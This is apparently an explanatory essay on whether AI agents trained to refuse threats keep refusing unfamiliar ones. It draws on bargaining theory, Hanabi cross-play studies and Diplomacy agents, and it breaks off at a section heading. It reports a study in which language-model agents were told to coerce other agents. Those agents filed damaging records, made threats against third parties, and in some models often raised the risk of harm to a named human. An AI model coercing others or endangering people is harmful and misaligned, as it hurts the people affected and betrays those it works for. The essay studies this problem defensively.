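# Do AI agents trained to refuse threats also refuse threats they have never met?

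## Threats, refusal and what an agent can learn from its training opponents

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task, such as booking a meeting, reviewing code or haggling over a price. It may deal with other agents, some of which stand to gain by threatening it. A developer can train an agent to refuse threats with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earned more reward more likely. The agent plays many rounds against simulated extortionists. If conceding invites more threats and refusing ends them, refusing earns more reward over time, so the agent learns to refuse.

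The simulated extortionists are only a small sample of what the agent may meet later. An agent that refuses all of them may have learnt something general about threats, or it may have learnt a habit that works only against these opponents. Researchers call the agents used in training the training population, and those kept back for testing the held-out population. No published experiment appears to have tested exactly whether refusal learnt with the training population holds when the held-out population makes new kinds of threat. The evidence therefore has to come from related work on games, network defence and negotiation.

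### What counts as a threat

A threat is a declared or implied plan to harm a target unless it complies, where the threatener would not want to do the harm otherwise. The last condition goes back to the economist Schelling (1980) in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He wrote that a threatener asserts he will do something if the other party behaves in a certain way, though he "would manifestly prefer not to do" it when that happens. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, apply the same test to agents built on language models. In one of their scenarios, a fraudulent directory firm tells a restaurant owner that unless he buys a listing, it will spread damaging rumours about him at its own expense. The firm wants the fee and gets nothing out of the rumours themselves.

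The condition in a threat has to concern the target's conduct. "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you" is conditional and menacing, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out, it does not appear to be aimed at getting the listener to do anything. Security researchers use the word "threat" more loosely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) counts secret collusion and the spread of privacy leaks as threats. An agent may well need protection from these, but they come with no demand for it to refuse.

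A warning can be worded exactly like a threat. "One more step and you are dead" could refer to a gun or to a loose rock overhead. Schelling used "warning" only for cases where the speaker would have reason to act anyway, so telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is a threat. Warnings about outside hazards are similar, because there too the harm follows non-compliance whether or not anyone is trying to apply pressure. Schelling thought such messages useful to both sides, since they prevent an outcome that neither wants.

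An offer makes the target better off than it would otherwise have been, and a threat makes it worse off. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* ties "otherwise" to a default option, roughly what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests, but admits that this notion is vague. A successful promise also has to be kept, whereas a successful threat is never carried out, as *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* explains. An extortionist can therefore threaten a hundred compliant targets for almost nothing, while a buyer who makes a hundred successful offers has to pay for all of them.

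A hard price demand is difficult to distinguish from a threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick identified a threat by comparing a proposal with the normal course of events. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer. A speaker's reluctance to follow through is not enough by itself to identify a threat either. A seller who says "4 or no sale" might secretly prefer selling at 3 to losing the buyer, so he would also rather not do what he announces. He differs from an extortionist because he does the buyer no harm, since a buyer who walks away still has everything he came with.

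Some cases are unclear under all of these tests. *Factors of extortion scenarios* concedes that if an egoist would by default leave a stranger to drown, a law that punishes him for not helping is technically extortion, although most people have good reason to support such a law. Anyone who labels training examples as "threat" or "not a threat" will have to make some judgement calls.

### When refusing pays

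Suppose that a demand costs the target 4, that the threatened harm would cost it 6, and that carrying out the threat would cost the threatener 1. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, modelled such an encounter as a game in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener accepts or punishes. If whatever the target hands over is worth 4 to the threatener as well, the payoffs are these, with the target's first:

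| | Threatener accepts | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | −4, +4 | −10, +3 |
| Target resists | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |

If the threatener is certain to punish resistance, the target does better by conceding (−4) than by refusing (−6). But once the target has resisted, the threatener gets −1 for punishing and 0 for backing down. Ellsberg called this the built-in implausibility of threats. He listed four ways around it: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational.

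An adaptive extortionist stops when threats gain it nothing, while a committed one threatens and punishes regardless. The share of committed extortionists in the population is *p*, and we assume for now that everyone knows how the target behaves. A known conceder receives a threat every time and loses 4 per encounter. Adaptive extortionists leave a known refuser alone and committed ones punish it, so it loses 6*p* per encounter on average. Refusing therefore loses less than conceding when 6*p* < 4, or *p* < 2/3. For a demand *d* and a harm *h*, the threshold is *d*/*h*.

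A refusal policy is a rule of not conceding to threats, even when the target would lose less in that encounter by conceding. The policy is valuable only because it deters threats. The 1 that the threatener loses by carrying out a threat doesn't enter the target's calculation, but it matters for deterrence. An extortionist that carries out every refused threat to stay credible gains 4 from each target that concedes and loses 1 on each that refuses, so it breaks even when one target in five concedes. Below that rate, it does better not to make threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the general point that threats are useless in a population whose members never give in and are quick to punish extortionists.

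A reputation for refusing takes time to form, and training may be too short for it. Suppose extortionists cannot see the target's policy in advance, each meets the target *n* times, and an adaptive one punishes the first refusal and then gives up. The refuser's average loss per encounter is now 6*p* + 6(1 − *p*)/*n*. Refusing is better than conceding when *p* is below about 0.63 with ten meetings and below 1/3 with two. With one meeting, it is never better. If a developer's training rounds end before any extortionist gives up, the agent will learn to concede, because conceding led to smaller losses in the encounters it had.

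A similar problem arises when an agent moves from one population to another. An agent trained where *p* is 0.2 loses 1.2 per encounter if it refuses and 4 if it concedes. In a population where *p* is 0.9, it loses 5.4 if it refuses. If it still refuses there, its refusal has carried over perfectly, but it loses 1.4 more per encounter than an agent that concedes. A change of population can therefore make a learned refusal the wrong choice, as well as make it fail to carry over, so counting refusals isn't enough to distinguish a good result from a bad one.

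This arithmetic probably understates the case for refusing, because it counts only the target's losses to existing extortionists, and giving in can also attract new ones. If each concession leads to a further loss *s* from new extortionists, the threshold rises to (4 + *s*)/6, and once *s* reaches 2, conceding is never better than refusing. The size of *s* depends on who sees the concession, and a simulation with a fixed set of opponents omits it.

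### Three rules that fit the same training data

Now suppose that the training population consists entirely of extortionists and that every one of them sends a message on the same pattern: "Hand over 4 or lose 6." At least three rules would have the agent refuse every time:

1. Refuse messages on that pattern.
2. Refuse whenever someone makes harm conditional on non-compliance.
3. Refuse every demand.

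All three rules earn the same reward in training, so which one the agent learns depends on other things, such as the design of its network, what it learnt beforehand and which features of the messages are easiest to pick up. The developer presumably wanted something close to the conditional-harm rule. The rules lead to different behaviour only in situations that training left out.

| New situation | Sensible answer | Message rule | Conditional-harm rule | Every-demand rule |
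|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied threat: "We'd like 4 from you. Warehouses do burn down." | Refuse, if *p* is low | No match, so the agent may well concede | Refuses, if the agent works out the unspoken condition | Refuses |
| Warning: "Spend 4 on moving your stock, or the river will ruin 6 worth of it." | Comply | Complies, unless the wording is too close to the pattern | Complies | Refuses and loses 6 |
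| Price ultimatum: "4 for these goods, or I sell elsewhere." The goods are worth 6 to the agent. | Accept | Accepts, with the same proviso | Accepts | Refuses and forgoes a gain of 2 |

When a threat doesn't match the message rule, training hasn't determined how the agent responds. The agent does what it would have done without the training, and if it considers only the single encounter, it will pay 4 to avoid losing 6.

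Immediate payoffs don't help the agent tell the three situations apart. Saying yes to a credible threat, to the flood warning or to the seller leaves the agent 2 better off than saying no. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion and trade in general have equivalent payoffs. The situations differ in how refusal affects later encounters. Adaptive extortionists go away when the agent refuses them, but refusing a flood warning doesn't prevent later floods. In the arithmetic above, a flood is equivalent to an extortionist population with *p* = 1.

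The conditional-harm rule is also not quite right, because it omits the second half of the definition. A landowner who tells a trespasser to leave or he will call the police is making harm conditional on non-compliance, so an agent following the rule would stay. But the landowner would want to call the police on a trespasser even if he weren't using the call as pressure, so by staying the agent only gets the police called. To respond correctly, the agent needs to estimate what the other party would want to do if no pressure were involved, and the message may contain no information about that.

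There is some evidence that language models respond to the form of a threat more than to its substance. In preliminary trials, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. A pointless threat is a threat to do something the target has no reason to mind, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They guess that this happens because the models' training text contains very few pointless threats, and a threat that looks pointless in such text usually turns out to matter to somebody. The models date from around 2024 and had not been trained to refuse threats, so the trials do not show trained refusal generalising badly. But the results fit the worry about training data. When the form of a threat and real harm nearly always occur together, the data do not determine which of the two a model will respond to.

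Another candidate rule is to judge a request on its merits and ignore any threat. This is a good rule, but it differs from refusing coerced requests as such, because an agent that follows it will approve a sound proposal even when a threat comes attached. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed one language-model agent to coerce another into approving a proposal. When the reviewing agent rejected a proposal after a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time it stated that the coercion had no bearing on its assessment. Every proposal in these review tasks was designed to have grounds for rejection, so both rules would lead to rejection and counting rejections cannot separate them. The reviewers' written reasons suggest that they judged the proposals on their merits, though a model's stated reasons are not always the actual reasons for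 its decision.

### How a threat can be new

A threat type is a class of threats with the same form. A threat can differ from the threats used in training in at least seven ways, and in several at once.

- The wording or the channel can change. Smith and colleagues gave the coercing agent tools for filing poor performance records or logging obstacles to a software release, and the target saw the results as system alerts. Across the review tasks, attackers imposed a cost through such tools in 65% of coercion transcripts and voiced a conditional threat in 54%. An agent whose training opponents only ever sent sentences has had no practice with a penalty that arrives before the demand.
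- The stakes can grow or shrink. With a harm of 40 behind a demand of 4, the threshold for *p* drops from 2/3 to 1/10. With a harm of 3, refusing is cheaper even in a single encounter with a committed threatener.
- The harm can fall on somebody else. Smith and colleagues recorded threats of this collateral kind in 40% of coercion transcripts, and three of the models they tested used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named human in 64–91% of theirs. An agent that counts only its own losses will "refuse" these threats out of indifference, which is hardly what its developer had in mind.
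- The threat can be implied. A grading scale in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), written for threats that a model makes to a user, gives full marks to a coercive conditional with a real consequence and also to veiled menace whose lever is clear in context. Menace that is jokey or deniable scores a half, an ominous tone with no identifiable harm scores 0.2, and a stern warning about outside risks scores zero. The scale can afford those middle values. An agent facing a demand has to pay or not pay.
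- The harm can be uncertain. A loss of 6 with probability *q* costs 6*q* on average, so in a single encounter refusing a demand for 4 is the cheaper course whenever *q* is below 2/3. An agent that has met only certain threats has had no occasion to learn this.
- One large demand can become many small ones. If the threatener asks for 1 and puts the same harm of 6 behind it, refusal pays only when *p* is below 1/6, and an agent that judges each demand separately will usually pay. Four such payments cost as much as the original demand, and nothing obliges the extortionist to stop at four.
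- The threatener can be committed where the training opponents were adaptive, or the reverse. Ellsberg's four techniques are all ways of looking committed, and an adaptive extortionist can use them too, so the target may misjudge which sort it has met.

New wording or a new channel doesn't change the right response to a threat, so an agent that stops refusing because of it has failed. But an agent may be right to switch to conceding when the stakes, the odds, the size of each demand or the threatener's commitment change, because these affect what it stands to gain or lose by refusing.

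### Three ways for learned refusal to fail

The obvious failure is that the agent fails to recognize a new threat and pays. An agent that follows the message rule makes this mistake as soon as an extortionist rephrases the demand.

The opposite failure is false refusal, in which the agent rejects something that is not a threat, such as a warning, an ordinary offer or a fair demand. This failure is easy to overlook because an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of threats. But its owner loses stock when the agent ignores a flood warning, and misses purchases when it rejects ordinary offers. Adding warnings and fair offers to the training population would rule out the every-demand rule, but not, by itself, the message rule.

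The remaining failure can arise when the extortionists are also learning. Suppose the agent starts answering each threat by repeating the demand word for word. The extortionists that train beside it find that the agent never pays after this reply, and they learn to give up when they see it, so refusal works very well in training. But a new extortionist, even an adaptive one that would have given up at a plain "no", takes the reply for a request to confirm the terms, waits for its money and then carries out the threat. The agent and its training partners have built a convention, a pattern of behaviour that works only because the other agents share it, even though a different pattern could have worked equally well. The problem doesn't show up in scores from the agent's own training population, so researchers look for it with cross-play, in which they score agents from separate training runs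 with one another.

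## Hanabi: agents that work only with their training partners

The clearest evidence of conventions that fail outside the training group comes from cooperative games. These games are an imperfect model of extortion, because nobody makes threats and all the players receive the same reward. But because the reward is shared, a conflict of interest cannot explain why two competent agents do badly together.

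Researchers usually train agents for such games by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with the same few partners throughout. Its self-play score is its score with those partners. In cross-play, researchers form new teams from agents trained in separate runs and score those teams. The runs may differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes an agent's starting state and the chance events of its training. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first.

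### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a one-move game to explain the problem. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of the same ten levers. They receive a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine better levers, because once one agent favours a lever, the other does best by pulling it too. Their self-play score is 1. A second pair, trained separately, also scores 1, but it too settles on one of the nine at random. If we match one agent from each pair, they pull the same lever with probability 1/9, so their expected cross-play score is about 0.11.

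The 0.9 lever is better for strangers because it is the only one they can single out. The other nine differ only in their labels, and the players have not agreed on any labels. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *x* and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the expected payoff is

0.9*x*² + (1 − *x*)²/9.

This is 0.11 when *x* is 0 and 0.9 when *x* is 1, and it is never higher than 0.9 in between. The odd lever would remain the best choice for strangers until its payoff fell below 1/9. Self-play agents never choose it, because in training they can always get 1. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 seeds, the self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play, the researchers' own method, earned 0.9 in both settings.

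Pulling the 0.9 lever makes sense only if the stranger reasons the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent trained against a fixed population of self-play agents would learn to pick among the nine levers at random. Its partners never pull the 0.9 lever, so pulling it would earn nothing. The agent learns a best response, the behaviour that earns most against opponents whose behaviour is fixed. A developer who trains an agent against scripted extortionists is also training it to learn a best response to those particular opponents.

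### How Other-Play works

Other-Play changes self-play so that agents gain nothing from arbitrary labels. It works in four steps:

1. The developer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are the reshufflings of the nine equal levers.
2. At the start of each training game, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent separately. In a card game, one agent's red may be the other agent's blue.
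3. The agents play, each seeing the game and choosing actions under its own labels, and the program translates their actions back into the real game.
4. The program updates the agents by ordinary reinforcement learning on the shared reward.

Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂) over pairs of policies. Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the list. A rule that treats all colours alike still works under Other-Play, but a rule such as "red means play your first card" no longer helps, because the partner's red is a different colour from one game to the next.

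### What happened in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are limited, players benefit from giving them more than their literal meaning, and partners who practise together can settle on these extra meanings.

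Hu and colleagues tested an existing self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. They then added Other-Play to both versions, using the reorderings of the five colours as symmetries. For each of the four methods, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and had every agent play 10,000 games with every other agent trained by the same method. The scores form a 12-by-12 cross-play matrix, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other 132 cells.

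| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

All four methods score about 24 in self-play, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. The auxiliary task helped more than Other-Play did, although it doesn't address symmetries. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about the cards.

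The grid also shows that when Other-Play was added to plain SAD, the agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, but as the networks grew more complicated, different strategies appeared and scores fell.

One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-Play got rid of conventions like this, which depend on a particular colour. But one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change that rule, so the training couldn't discourage it.

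Training with more partners did not solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, with each agent practising with all the others in its population. The agents scored about 23.4 within their own population and about 20 with the other one. This loss was much smaller than plain SAD's, but these agents were also more alike in design and seldom used colour hints. The two populations gave those hints different meanings. Evidently, a group that learns together can share a private convention just as a pair can.

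A low cross-play score shows that a convention existed but not what it was, as Fukushima and Puphal (2026) note in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. To measure conventions directly, they calculate how often a player's cards should fail if hints carry only their literal meaning, then compare this with how often the cards do fail. Agents trained to read hints literally failed only 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted. In a series of agents trained to read more and more into hints, those furthest along failed 21.7 points less often than predicted, and human players from an online Hanabi community failed 26.2 points less often.

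Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the agents from making plays that relied on a convention. Blocking one kind of play lowered the score little more than blocking the same number of plays at random, because some of the blocked plays came back in other situations. Blocking several kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each kind separately added up to only 0.77. So if a developer removes a stock reply that a refusing agent relies on, the agent may come to rely on another.

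### Conventions that relabelling misses

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best method that independent developers could agree on. Treutlein and colleagues turned this claim into a formal problem. Each developer receives a randomly relabeled copy of the same game, trains a team on it and keeps one agent. The agents from different developers then play together. The task is to find the one learning method that all the developers should use. Other-Play does not solve this problem, because the original proof assumed that only one policy would be best.

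Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled. The levers have no labels, so both players pick at random in the first round and earn 0 on average. If they happen to match, they can earn 1 in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they can only pick at random again. Two players who follow the same rule, repeat or switch, therefore earn an average total of 1/2 over the two rounds. If one repeats and the other switches, they mismatch in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and their average total is −1/2.

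The two rules score equally under Other-Play, and separate training runs learned incompatible ones. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, rather than poor optimisation, may explain why SAD with Other-Play still scores over 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

Treutlein and colleagues also found a fix. Each developer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a fixed formula that all the developers share, and keeps the policy that scores highest. The formula is a neural network with random weights, so the scores are arbitrary, but all the developers end up with compatible agents. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method is optimal for the formal problem. They then argued that the formal problem must be the wrong one, because agreeing on a random formula is another arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without those. They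 propose that developers should be allowed to share only general ideas for a method, not seeds, parameters or code, though they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) widened the list of symmetries instead. An ordinary symmetry has to leave the rules of the game unchanged, while an expected return symmetry only has to turn the best self-play policies into other policies that do equally well, even if the game then takes a different course. The developer doesn't need to know these symmetries in advance. Each agent's training program first produces several self-play policies and freezes them. It then searches for relabellings under which the frozen policies still score well, and trains a new agent with Other-Play on the best relabellings it finds.

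In Hanabi, ordinary self-play agents scored 24.04 in self-play and 4.02 in cross-play. Other-Play with all 120 colour reorderings raised the cross-play score to 8.61, while 11 learned symmetries raised it to 21.64 and lowered the self-play score by only 0.3 points. Each agent learned its symmetries independently. In Overcooked V2, a cooperative kitchen game, average cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from about 162 to 28, so the gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because agents did worse with their own partners. The method also fails on the two-lever game, because no relabelling of the levers turns repeating into switching.

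### How different were the strangers?

In most of these tests, the new partners differed little from the training partners, because they had learnt the same game by the same method. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes the aim of zero-shot coordination as compatibility across implementations, in particular across random seeds of a single implementation. Real developers would write their own code and make many small choices differently.

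In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether those choices matter. They made 22 implementations of Other-Play, which differed in details such as the type of network, its starting weights and the schedule for adjusting the size of learning steps. They trained each with eight seeds, producing 176 policies. They discarded 11 implementations whose self-play scores fell below 5, because an incompetent partner does badly with everyone. Among the remaining 11, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so there is no sign that the implementation differences lowered scores.

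The result suggests that testing across seeds is a fair substitute for testing across independent programmers, at least for Other-Play. Wolski and colleagues used one underlying learning algorithm and one game, Yokai, which two of them had helped propose as an alternative to Hanabi. They leave open whether other games and methods would give the same result. All their agents also had the same goal and the same general approach to reaching it, and a stranger may share neither.

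Human partners are a harder test. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with a self-play bot and one with an Other-Play bot. The self-play bot had scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. With people, it averaged 9.15 and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 and lost all three in 45%. It did better than the self-play bot on 15 of the 20 deals, worse on three and equally well on two.

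A self-play bot that kept nearly all its points with agents trained from other random seeds lost more than half of them with people, though some of that drop presumably comes from ordinary human mistakes. *The Convention Gap* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work on Hanabi and Overcooked that AI agents' scores with each other need not predict how well they cooperate with humans.

In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) studied why agents play better with some unfamiliar partners than with others. They trained 30 Hanabi agents with three self-play methods and scored all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they estimated how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner. Pairings with more similar partners tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 across the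 three methods. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents had learnt habits fitted to particular partners.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the agents less dependent on their partners. In the last 100 of 500 rounds of training, they replaced the partner's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time. SAD's cross-play score rose slightly with agents trained by the same method, from 14.12 to 14.70, and rose from 11.32 to 13.19 with agents trained by other methods. The other two methods also improved on both measures. Other-Play lowered all the scores, and SAD's score with agents trained by the same method fell from 14.12 to 11.35. This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because they varied the network design as well as the seed, while Yu and colleagues varied only the seed.

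### Language models bring conventions with them

An agent built on a language model may have conventions before any joint training starts. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a small game called Cat & Dog. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and has to help the other player, Bob, guess which it is. She can signal by leaving a light on or off, which doesn't affect the team's reward, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which reduces the reward by 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1. A correct guess earns the team 10, a wrong one loses 10, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

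Players who have agreed on what the light means can earn 10. Without an agreement, a guess based on the light earns 0 on average, so Alice does better to remove the wall, which guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. Many models still used the light without one. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched it on for a cat, which worked when it played with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light switched on naturally meant a dog. In one failed game, Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code to the other.

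Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This made results worse, though it should have helped a model that had a stable idea of the natural code. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, although it had no consistent code to use instead. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had chosen the safe option before the change, so more capable models did not reliably coordinate better. Giving all the agents the same written principles for coordination helped, and in Cat & Dog it led them to choose the safe option consistently.

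A Hanabi test in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence against this pattern. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9, teams of only o4-mini scored 11.3, and teams that mixed the two language models scored somewhere in between, without the collapse seen in SAD agents. This evidence is preliminary and covers one pair of models. Both models also scored far below the 24 points of trained Hanabi agents, so they may have had few private conventions for a new partner to misunderstand.

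### When the players want different things

Unlike Hanabi players, a threatener and its target do not share one reward. Conventions would matter much less in a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. All optimal policies in such a game are interchangeable, as Treutlein and colleagues note, at least against an opponent who also plays optimally. If extortion were a game of this kind, an agent could learn one sound way to refuse and use it against everyone.

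But in extortion both sides lose when the extortionist carries out the threat, so it isn't pure conflict. In the earlier example, the extortionist demands 4, and punishing a refusal takes 6 from the target and 1 from the extortionist. Two arrangements are stable. Either the extortionist punishes refusal and the target concedes, or the target always refuses and the extortionist gives up. Separate training runs could settle on different arrangements. If a target that has learnt to refuse then meets an extortionist that has learnt to punish, the target loses 6 and the extortionist loses 1, which is worse for both than either arrangement. The game resembles the lever game, except that the extortionist prefers the first arrangement and the target prefers the second.

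Agents have also overfitted to each other in experiments with a setting that combined cooperation and competition. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced joint-policy correlation, which measures how much independently learning agents depend on the particular agents they trained with, and found that the overfitting became more severe as the agents saw less of their surroundings. This is worrying for threats, because a target usually cannot see whether the extortionist is committed or bluffing.

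Lanctot and colleagues proposed training each new agent as an approximate best response to a mixture of earlier agents, then adding it to the collection. They kept every earlier agent in the mixture. Otherwise, a new agent might train only against the opponents that a game-theoretic solution favours and get no practice in situations those opponents never bring about.

The trouble with signals seems most likely to carry over from Hanabi. An extortionist gains nothing from a threat that the target doesn't notice, so both sides have a use for a recognisable way of making threats. An adaptive extortionist and a determined refuser also both benefit if the extortionist can tell that a refusal is final, because the target avoids the harm and the extortionist avoids the loss it would take by punishing. If they learn together, they may settle on signals for "this is a threat" and "this is my last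 word" that are as arbitrary as the colour hints in Hanabi. An agent that didn't train with them may then not understand either signal.

But refusal signals are probably less stable than Hanabi hints. A Hanabi player has no reason to mislead its partner, while a target that is about to concede would also benefit from sending the signal that makes extortionists give up. If enough targets bluff, extortionists that are still learning have reason to ignore the signal and punish once to see whether the target concedes. Scripted extortionists don't learn, so they can't build a convention with the agent, but the agent can still fit its behaviour to their scripts, as the lever-puller does when it trains against a fixed population.

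A developer could borrow the idea behind Other-Play and randomly vary the wording and channel of threats during training. This should discourage an agent from refusing only messages that fit one pattern. But the developer would have to know which changes, such as rewording a demand, leave a threat essentially the same, and which, such as raising the threatened harm, do not. Rewording threats also wouldn't discourage an agent from refusing every demand, because that policy doesn't depend on the wording. Shuffling colours similarly left "any colour hint means play your fifth card" in place because that rule doesn't depend on which colour is named.

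Zero-shot coordination also assumes that the stranger wants to be easy to work with, whereas an extortionist looks for the message that gets the agent to pay. If agents from separate runs of the same training method play well together, that would therefore be weak evidence that refusal holds up against new extortionists. The self-play Hanabi bot's score fell from about 21 points to 9 when it played with people, even though they were trying to help it.

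## Diplomacy: self-taught agents among players with other habits

Diplomacy, a board game set in early twentieth-century Europe, is closer to extortion than Hanabi is, because its players want different things. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Hardly anyone can win alone, so neighbours form alliances while each looks for a chance to attack the other. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages. They only write orders for their armies and fleets, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A player can offer an alliance by supporting a neighbour's attack, and can deter attacks by keeping units near the border or by striking back. The others have to work out from these moves who will yield and who will retaliate.

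If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. A player with 10 centres, facing six players with 4 each, scores 100/196, or 51%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is about 14.3%. Two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, so cooperation matters even though only one player can win the game.

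### How DORA learned to play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. It has two neural networks, which start with random weights. One proposes orders, and the other estimates how well each player will do from a given position. On each turn of a practice game, the program goes through four steps:

1. It samples 250 possible sets of orders for each player and keeps the 50 that the first network rates most likely.
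2. It looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium among these, a combination of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only its own.
3. It makes small changes to promising orders, adds any that improve a player's result, and solves for the equilibrium again. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal sets of orders, so sampling alone would miss many good ones.
4. It usually plays the equilibrium strategies, and trains both networks on the result.

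All the players in these practice games are copies of DORA.

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against five leading players, including the top-ranked one, and averaged 78% after a correction for luck. But when the researchers froze DORA and trained a new agent to beat it, that agent won 90.5% of its games. Extra search during play reduced this only to 85.8%. An agent can therefore beat the best humans and still have weaknesses that an opponent can find by practising against it. An extortionist that can try many threats on the same unchanging target could look for weaknesses in the same way.

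### One agent among six

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a separate DORA agent and compared it with three agents that used human data. DipNet imitates human players. SearchBot, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, combines imitation with a search one turn ahead. The researchers trained the third agent themselves. It started from human play and improved through self-play, but the original human-based network still proposed orders in its training games. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another.

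| Lone agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

These results don't fit a simple ranking from weak to strong, because a stronger agent should score above 14.3% when it plays alone against six copies of a weaker one. SearchBot scores 1.1% against six DORAs, and DORA scores 11.0% against six SearchBots. DORA and the human-started agent also each do very badly when the other is in the majority.

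Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA with a different random seed. One agent scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed. A difference in skill can't explain why both scored below average, because only one of them could be the weaker player. The researchers concluded that separate runs may reach different equilibria, each of which works well among agents that share it and badly for an outsider.

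The rules of Diplomacy make this plausible. A support order only works if it names the exact move that the other unit makes. When two allies attack a third player, one has to attack while the other supports it, and both have to choose the same target. Several arrangements may work equally well, as in the lever game. But the attacker takes the territory, so the allies may disagree about which arrangement they want.

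Starting from human play didn't prevent this, because self-play gradually moved the agents away from human play. The human-started agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but 28.4% after 300,000. A version that also updated, during training, the network that proposes its orders scored only 20.5% after 100,000 updates. Training a threat-refusing agent for longer with the same partners could likewise improve its results with them while making it worse with strangers.

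### Keeping the agent close to human play

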